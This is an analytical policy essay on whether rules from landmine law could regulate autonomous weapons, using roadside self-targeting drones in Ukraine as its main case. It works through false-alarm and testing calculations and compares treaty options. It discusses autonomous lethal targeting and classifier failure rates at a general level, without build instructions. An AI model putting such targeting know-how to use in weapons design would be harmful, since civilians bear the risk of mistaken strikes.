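| Mobility | Normally stays where it lands | Fixed, like a sentry gun, or mobile, like a drone | Often mobile and able to change its route |
| Active life | Up to decades | Often minutes or hours, longer if it waits on the ground | Depends on the vehicle and its power supply |
| Remains | Live explosives | Unexploded warheads | Unexploded warheads |
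| Cost and spread | Cheap; armed groups make their own | Often cheap enough to use in large numbers | Expensive to develop, but software is cheap to copy |
| Dual-use parts | Simple parts, but the finished mine has no civilian use | Cameras, processors and image classifiers | The same, plus general AI models and research |
| Visible victims | Recognisable leg injuries | Same wounds as from a piloted weapon | Same wounds, with the software's role harder to trace |
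| Military value | Modest and disputed | High where jamming cuts off pilots | Potentially very high, but uncertain |

**Mobility and active life.** A drone that searches for targets for half an hour will not hit a farmer ten years later. Lewis is right that this removes one of the main reasons for banning mines. But while it is flying, the drone may endanger everyone within several kilometres, whereas a mine endangers only people close to it. Fences and warning signs are little use against a weapon that can fly over them, so an army would have to limit where the drone can go. A drone left waiting on the ground is much more like a mine, particularly if its explosive outlasts its battery.

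Nunn fears that autonomous targeting will require a clean-up like the one after mines, but with nothing physical to remove, because it spreads through software, training and purchasing. The comparison is strained because old software cannot injure a child in a field, and an army that wanted to could delete it from its drones far faster than anyone could clear a minefield. The main difficulty would be persuading an army to give up software it had come to rely on. Unexploded warheads would still need ordinary clearance, whatever software had guided them.

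**Cost and dual-use parts.** Mines spread to armed groups because they were easy to make, and the ban did not stop these groups from improvising their own. Cheap drones pose a similar problem for both kinds of AI. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper published by Thailand's foreign ministry, identifies dual use as one of the main complications in controlling AI. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could destroy their stockpiles because mines had no other use, but they could not do the same with cameras or image classifiers, which also have civilian uses.

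Human Rights Watch replies that the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use by banning toxic chemicals only as weapons. A treaty could define prohibited AI weapons in the same way. However, the chemical treaty also relies on inspectors, and it is far from clear what inspectors would look for in a software company.

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it is fairly easy to prove afterwards that someone used a mine or a blinding laser, but an army can hide its use of autonomy. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, whether simple or sophisticated, would therefore struggle to produce the kind of casualty figures that helped to ban mines.

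**Military value.** The mine ban is probably too encouraging a precedent. Five states left it to regain mines without clearly showing what extra military value mines would give them. Governments would have stronger reasons to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons that keep working when the enemy jams radio links. Horowitz and Macdonald also expect autonomous systems to help defend against large numbers of missiles, where a human operator might be too slow. Some simple systems would be useful for this, and sophisticated AI might have many more uses that armies cannot yet foresee.

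### Simple triggers and sophisticated AI

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern AI weapons need their own rules. Older autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, mostly follow fixed instructions and behave predictably. The paper calls for extra oversight of any weapon that cannot function without machine learning and whose learned component helps decide on the use of lethal force.

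That line would put a drone with a narrow image classifier in the same group as far more complex systems. There is good reason to do so, because even a narrow classifier can fail in ways a pressure plate cannot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. But a narrow classifier that stays the same after testing is much easier to regulate than a system that reasons about a whole battlefield.

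With a simple weapon, a treaty can refer directly to the trigger. States can prohibit weapons that fire when a person approaches, or require a minimum weight for a mine meant for vehicles. Engineers can then measure how often the trigger makes a mistake. The expected number of mistaken strikes depends on that rate and on how many civilians the weapon encounters:

*expected mistaken strikes = error rate per encounter × number of civilian encounters*

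Sauer asks whether an anti-tank mine with a classifier would be safe enough if it mistook one civilian vehicle in a million for a tank, or whether the limit should be one in ten million. Suppose an army places 1,000 such mines beside roads, and 100 civilian vehicles pass each mine every day for 30 days. Over those three million encounters, the army should expect about three mistaken strikes at the higher error rate and 0.3 at the lower one. Switching the mines off after 15 days, or choosing roads with half the traffic, would halve the expected number.

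The calculation shows how limits on place and time can make up for an imperfect sensor. It also shows how much testing is needed to support a claim of high accuracy. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a million, engineers would need about three million test encounters without a mistake. They could use recorded sensor data for many of these, but the recordings would have to resemble the vehicles, weather and roads the mine would meet in use. A million recordings of the same few lorries would prove very little. The test would also not cover an enemy who tried to fool the sensor.

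Sophisticated AI makes each part of this harder. A system that uses a vehicle's movements, recent radio messages and reports from other drones has no single trigger that a treaty can describe. It may treat the same lorry differently depending on what else is happening. Testers could try the system in many situations but would struggle to say how well those represented a real battle. If the system attacked a bus, investigators might be unable to work out why.

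Updates are another problem, because an army may change the software after testing it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for a review after updates but does not define how substantial a change must be to require new testing. Simple weapons can have this problem too. If an army retrains a drone's classifier every few weeks to recognise new camouflage, last month's error rate may no longer apply.

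The 1996 protocol could require every anti-personnel mine to give detectors as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron, and that requirement still makes sense 30 years later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that fixed rules can keep up with AI, so they propose a voluntary international body that would keep revising the standards, while each government tested its own weapons. The history of mines gives reason to be wary of letting governments test their own weapons, since the duds found in Kuwait cast doubt on the Pentagon's figures for its self-destructing mines.

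Mine law is also a poor guide to AI that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. The exception for mines fired on command makes sense because the operator can see who is approaching. A soldier who approves targets from an AI-generated list still gives the order, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when they have little time. The soldier might approve a strike without knowing why the system chose the target or being able to check it. A rule that only required a person to fire the weapon would not address this problem.

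More capable AI could also do better than a simple trigger. It might notice that soldiers are surrendering or that a bus has stopped beside a tank, as Lewis hoped, which a pressure plate can't do however much it is tested. But governments have no agreed way to establish how reliably an AI system would recognise a surrender in battle, and they would need one before they could safely relax the limits on where and when such systems may be used.

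## What rules could simple autonomous weapons take from mine law?

Mine law limits what may set a device off, how long it stays live and where an army may put it. Each limit could be adapted to a small drone that waits beside a road, watches traffic through a camera and attacks any vehicle its classifier labels a tank. Both armies in Ukraine already use drones that wait for targets, and both have tried drones that choose their own targets. There is little public evidence that either army has combined these features in one drone, but the parts are cheap and available.

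### Simple autonomous drones in Ukraine

Most of the waiting drones have pilots. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, relays Ukrainian reports from early 2026 that Russian crews control some of theirs through fibre-optic cables. The drone maker RSI Europe says such a drone could in theory wait for a week with only minimal systems running, but operators usually need it to wait only four to eight hours, and they choose when to wake it. dev.ua reports that Ukrainian developers are already extending the wait beyond a week. Oleniak reports in *Russian forces set deadly drone traps on Ukrainian roads to kill civilians* that Ukraine's border guard service accuses Russian crews of using waiting drones against civilian vehicles.

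On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then choose its exact target, most likely a propane tank, by itself. The drone hit a wall instead. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

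The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage, but it is fairly detailed. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the six or so that flew that day sent no radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so the experts could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. This is the strongest finding, because the computer and missing antenna show only that a drone could have chosen its own target. Reporters saw two similar drones, but Meduza notes that their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

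Accounts differ on how common these drones are. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used one fully autonomous type, the V2U, in combat. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), a Ukrainian defence adviser said Russia was adding AI "on all fronts" to ordinary Molniya drones, the type used in Zaporizhzhia. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes autonomous Ukrainian drones pounding Russian supply lines. But "AI" often means only that the drone locks on to a target its pilot has already chosen, and Meduza reports that this was the only large-scale use of machine vision until the summer of 2026. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully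 autonomous drones as plausible within a few years, but not yet a reality.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed one of Ukraine's autonomous weapons tests, from about 2024. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions were hardly more selective than a tripwire, so the main safeguard for civilians was the choice of area.

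### One drone beside a road

Suppose the roadside drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank and recognises 90 per cent of real tanks. If 1,000 civilian vehicles and two tanks pass while it waits, it will raise on average 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 false alarm and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true ones. More than a third of its alarms will therefore be false, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly, because far more civilian vehicles than tanks pass it.

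| Situation | Civilian vehicles | Tanks | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road | 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Busy road, half the time | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Nearly empty road | 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Busy road, sensor 100 times better | 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.6% |

Moving the drone to a road with 10 civilian vehicles reduces false alarms as much as making the sensor a hundred times better. An army can often move the drone in an afternoon, and anyone watching the road can check the result.

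A shorter wait also reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes the drone more selective only when the army has some idea when the tanks will come. If tanks are equally likely to come at any time, halving the wait halves the true alarms as well. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles spread evenly over a day, about ten pass every 14 minutes. An army that knew a tank column was a quarter of an hour away could switch the drone on just before the column arrived, so that few civilian vehicles passed while it was on.

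These figures rest on two assumptions. One is that the drone can keep attacking after its first shot, as a sentry gun can. A real drone usually explodes in its first attack, so the order in which vehicles arrive matters. If the two tanks come at random points in the traffic, the drone has about a 71 per cent chance of attacking a tank and a 29 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If both tanks come last, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle before either tank arrives rises to 63 per cent.

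The other assumption is that each vehicle is an independent sighting. In practice the same milk lorry may pass every morning, and if its shape makes the classifier err once, it may do so every time. The average could still be one error in 1,000 across the country's roads, but the errors would be concentrated on a few roads and drivers. Bad light or snow could also cluster errors by degrading the sensor's readings for hours.

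The false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold for attack. A classifier usually gives each object a score, and the drone attacks objects that score above the threshold. A crew that was missing too many tanks could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but the drone would also attack more objects by mistake. The rate that engineers measured before delivery would then no longer apply.

A classifier raises many more alarms over civilian vehicles when its target is a type that civilians also drive. Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (2026) reports that Ukrainian AI drones hunt Russian supply vehicles up to 80 kilometres behind the front, including the *buhanka*, a boxy van in wide civilian use. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles on the road were buhankas. A classifier that recognised 90 per cent of them would raise 180 alarms over civilian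 vans. A better sensor would not solve this, because the classifier would have identified each of those vans correctly.

### From mine rules to drone rules

The table sets each mine rule beside a possible rule for the roadside drone.

| Mine rule | Counterpart for the drone | What it would fail to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on devices that a person sets off | No target profile that represents people, and no trigger that a pedestrian can set off | People inside or beside a vehicle; a later software change |
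| Limit on active life | A timer that ends its ability to attack, with a back-up | Every mistake before the deadline; the explosive left behind |
| Marked or emptied areas | A road closed to civilians, and software that keeps the drone within set boundaries | Civilians who enter anyway; a drone that misjudges its own position |
| Recording of where weapons are | A log of each drone's position, software version, and start and end times | Drones that crash elsewhere; logs that an army hides or falsifies |
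| Detectability for clearance | Visible markings and a reliable sign that the drone is safe to approach | Drones under snow or leaves; a faulty safety sign |
| Limits on transfers | No supply of complete drones or targeting software to armed groups | Cameras, computers and free software bought separately |
| Clearance and help for victims | A duty to collect or destroy unused drones, and care for anyone they injure | The injury itself; drones on ground the army has lost |

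The ban on person-triggered devices would not cover a drone that searches only for military tanks. It also would not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose software was apparently searching for propane tanks. A second rule, allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, would have covered that drone.

Closing the road would do the most good, but it would reveal an ambush, and an army can rarely close a road behind enemy lines. Software boundaries are easier to impose there. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person. Such a boundary could keep a drone from chasing a vehicle into a village, but it would not protect a bus inside the boundary. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images could also get lost after snow or shelling.

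The 1996 fencing rule exempts some mines for up to 72 hours if soldiers watch them from nearby. A similar exception could suit a drone that waits for eight hours. However, a crew close enough to turn back a bus could usually decide for itself whether to attack a tank, so the drone would not need to make that decision.

Rules on records could carry over almost unchanged. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires minefield records to include the type of fuse and how long the mines stay live. Newly made mines must also be marked with their country of origin, month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. For a drone, the equivalent of the fuse type is the classifier version and the threshold its crew set. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read much of this from the wreckage only because it wasn't encrypted, and Russia could easily start encrypting it. A treaty would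 therefore have to require the army that launched the drone to keep the record.

If the drone is not legally a mine, the existing duties are weaker. The annex to CCW Protocol V, which covers unexploded and abandoned munitions, calls only for states to "endeavour" to record where they used munitions, how many and of what type. States apply the annex voluntarily, according to the text published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute. The duty to clear is firmer. Under the version published by the UK government (2023), each party is responsible for clearing the territory it controls, and an army that has lost the ground must help where feasible once the fighting ends. A new instrument would therefore add more by requiring records than by repeating the duty to clear.

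A drone is easier to find than a plastic mine because its motors contain plenty of metal, but it is harder to tell whether it can still attack. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and a deminer could not tell their state from the outside. The 1996 rules also forbid mines designed to explode in response to an ordinary mine detector. Drones need a similar rule for clearance machines, many of which are armoured and run on tracks, because a classifier could easily mistake one for a tank.

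Transfer limits would be the least effective rule to take from mine law. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but it told reporters that the module is widely available through resellers and that it cannot track each one, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile with markings from March 2025, three years into Western sanctions. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors. Sanctions have not kept these parts from Russia, so a treaty clause is unlikely to keep them from a small armed group that needs only twenty.

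### A shut-off that works 999 times in 1,000

Amended Protocol II allows up to 10 per cent of scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to one in 1,000 to still function as mines after 120 days. It sets no such limits for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a shut-off only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC would be stricter with autonomous weapons. If the user cannot intervene in time, it wants the weapon to have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a back-up that disables it once it no longer serves its military purpose. This closely follows the protocol's 1996 wording for scattered anti-vehicle mines, but omits "to the extent feasible". The ICRC gives no maximum failure rate, but a treaty could take one from the rule for anti-personnel mines.

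The deadlines would have to change, since 30 and 120 days make no sense for a drone that waits for eight hours. Suppose a treaty set the first deadline at eight hours and the second a day later, and an army posted 1,000 drones, each beside a road that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles a day. Up to 100 drones could miss the first deadline. If 100 did, they would meet 100,000 civilian vehicles before the second. If the drones mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, they would raise about 100 false alarms, or strike about 63 vehicles if each drone could attack only once. After the second deadline, no more than one drone should still be live.

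The 10 per cent allowance is therefore too generous for a drone on a busy road. Reducing it to 1 per cent would cut the false alarms in that extra day to about ten. This should be achievable, because the first shut-off can be a software clock, and these rarely fail as often as 10 per cent of the time. The battery is a natural back-up, because the drone cannot fly or use its sensors without power.

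A drone with a flat battery does not meet the 1996 definition of self-deactivation, which requires the "irreversible" exhaustion of a part, because somebody could replace the battery. The drone can also still be dangerous if its explosive has a separate trigger. The 1996 rules forbid anti-handling devices that keep working after the mine they protect has stopped, and a drone treaty could adopt that rule unchanged. The treaty should probably favour neutralisation over self-destruction, because a drone that blows itself up on schedule may do so near civilians.

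### How many tests?

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shut-off fails less than once in 1,000 times, engineers need enough trials that a worse device would very probably have failed at least once. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The engineers need this to be no more than 5 per cent:

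*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

So they need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one drone fails, they need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim. The drone's true failure rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A drone with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

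In each trial, the engineers would arm a drone, let the deadline pass and then drive a suitable target in front of it. Running 100 trials on each of 30 drones would test the software but give little evidence about faults in the other drones from the factory. The engineers would need drones from many production batches, including some that were wet, frozen or damaged by a hard landing. A large army could afford this. The Ukrainian adviser said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, so 3,000 drones would be about three days' losses.

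Testing the false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 takes the same number of trials, but these are easier to run, because a camera beside a road with 1,000 vehicles a day would film 3,000 in three days. However, the formula only holds if the trials are independent, and many would involve the same vehicles in the same weather. Simulation has a related weakness. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had been "trained in virtual reality", and a test in the same virtual world could repeat its designers' mistakes.

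Limiting where the weapon can be used makes it easier to test as well as safer. An army could reach the table's figure of 0.01 false alarms on the busy road by improving the sensor to one error in 100,000 sightings, but proving that error rate would take about 300,000 error-free sightings. On the road with ten civilian vehicles, the army could support the same figure with 3,000 error-free sightings and a traffic count.

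### Three packages

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots favour **a ban on person-triggered weapons, with limits on the rest**. The roadside drone would be lawful only against objects such as tanks, for a limited time and, under the ICRC's proposals, only where there are no civilians. Most of the busy-road cases above would be illegal.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument. The seven governments that proposed a protocol in November would probably join early. The paper also says that more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations. But that draft did not contain the ban on targeting people, so fewer states probably support the whole package. The United States and Russia would stay out for now, and Ukraine might too, since it is testing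 self-targeting weapons while at war.

The campaign points to a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. The 66 parties would be just enough, but accepting a draft as a basis for talks is a much smaller step than voting to hold those talks over American and Russian objections. States at the conference might also disagree about whether its decisions required consensus. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

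An armed group could still build a drone that finds and attacks people, but the ban would at least make the offence simple to describe. Armed groups could also pledge to respect it, as dozens have done with the ban on mines.

One option is to limit only how the weapons are used, as John Lewis favoured in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*. A drone that hunts people would then be legal in the right place, with a good enough sensor. Sauer also wants binding rules on human control without a blanket ban, but he thinks "quantifiable limits" are impossible because autonomy is a function, not a kind of weapon. He is right that inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons as they count warheads. But the 1996 protocol set a numerical limit on the share of devices still live after a deadline, and engineers can measure that share for any drone.

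The main advantage of modelling autonomous weapons rules on the 1996 mine rules, rather than on the mine ban, is that more military powers might join. The most plausible candidates are China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea, which accepted the 1996 rules but refused the ban. A grace period helped persuade reluctant states in 1996. One for drones could be much shorter, because adding a timer may require only a software update.

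In November, Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, and the United States wanted a non-binding document. These two states matter most in the current talks, and neither has so far offered to join a treaty. Dropping the ban on targeting people to attract them would therefore be a definite loss, with no assurance that either would join.

Even willing armed groups would probably find these rules the hardest to follow. A group working in a garage cannot run 3,000 trials. It could more realistically follow limits on place and time. The treaty could bind such groups in civil wars, as the 1996 protocol does.

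Russia favours relying on existing law alone, and the United States leans towards this. The basic rules on attacks already bind every state, so states would not need to join a new treaty. States party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of war, must also review each new weapon before using it. The ICRC argues that they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects targets.

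Existing law covers the clearest wrongs. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a civilian object, attacking it with any weapon was illegal, whether a person or a machine chose the propane tank. The law is less helpful with the roadside drone. One army's lawyers might approve using it on the busy road because destroying two tanks is worth the risk of a false alarm, while another's might reject it, and neither army would have to publish the error rate or the traffic count. Kramer reports that some experts would require weapons to have AI, since an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. That argument is reasonable for the nearly empty road. It is weaker for the busy one, because a shell lands within minutes at a place its crew chose, while the drone may still be scanning traffic hours after launch.

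Armed groups would face only existing law, which they already break when they attack civilians. According to CSIS, Russian volunteers and civilian engineers developed the Molniya at "garage" level before the state paid for mass production. A group without state backing probably could not make thousands of self-targeting drones, but it could make a few, and none of the three packages would stop it from buying the parts.

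The ban with limits is the best of the three. It covers drones that target people, for which no sensor can ever be good enough, and its strictest conditions are on place and time, which the calculation shows help as much as a far better classifier. It would be stronger if it also set a maximum failure rate for the shut-off, which neither the ICRC nor the expert group has proposed.
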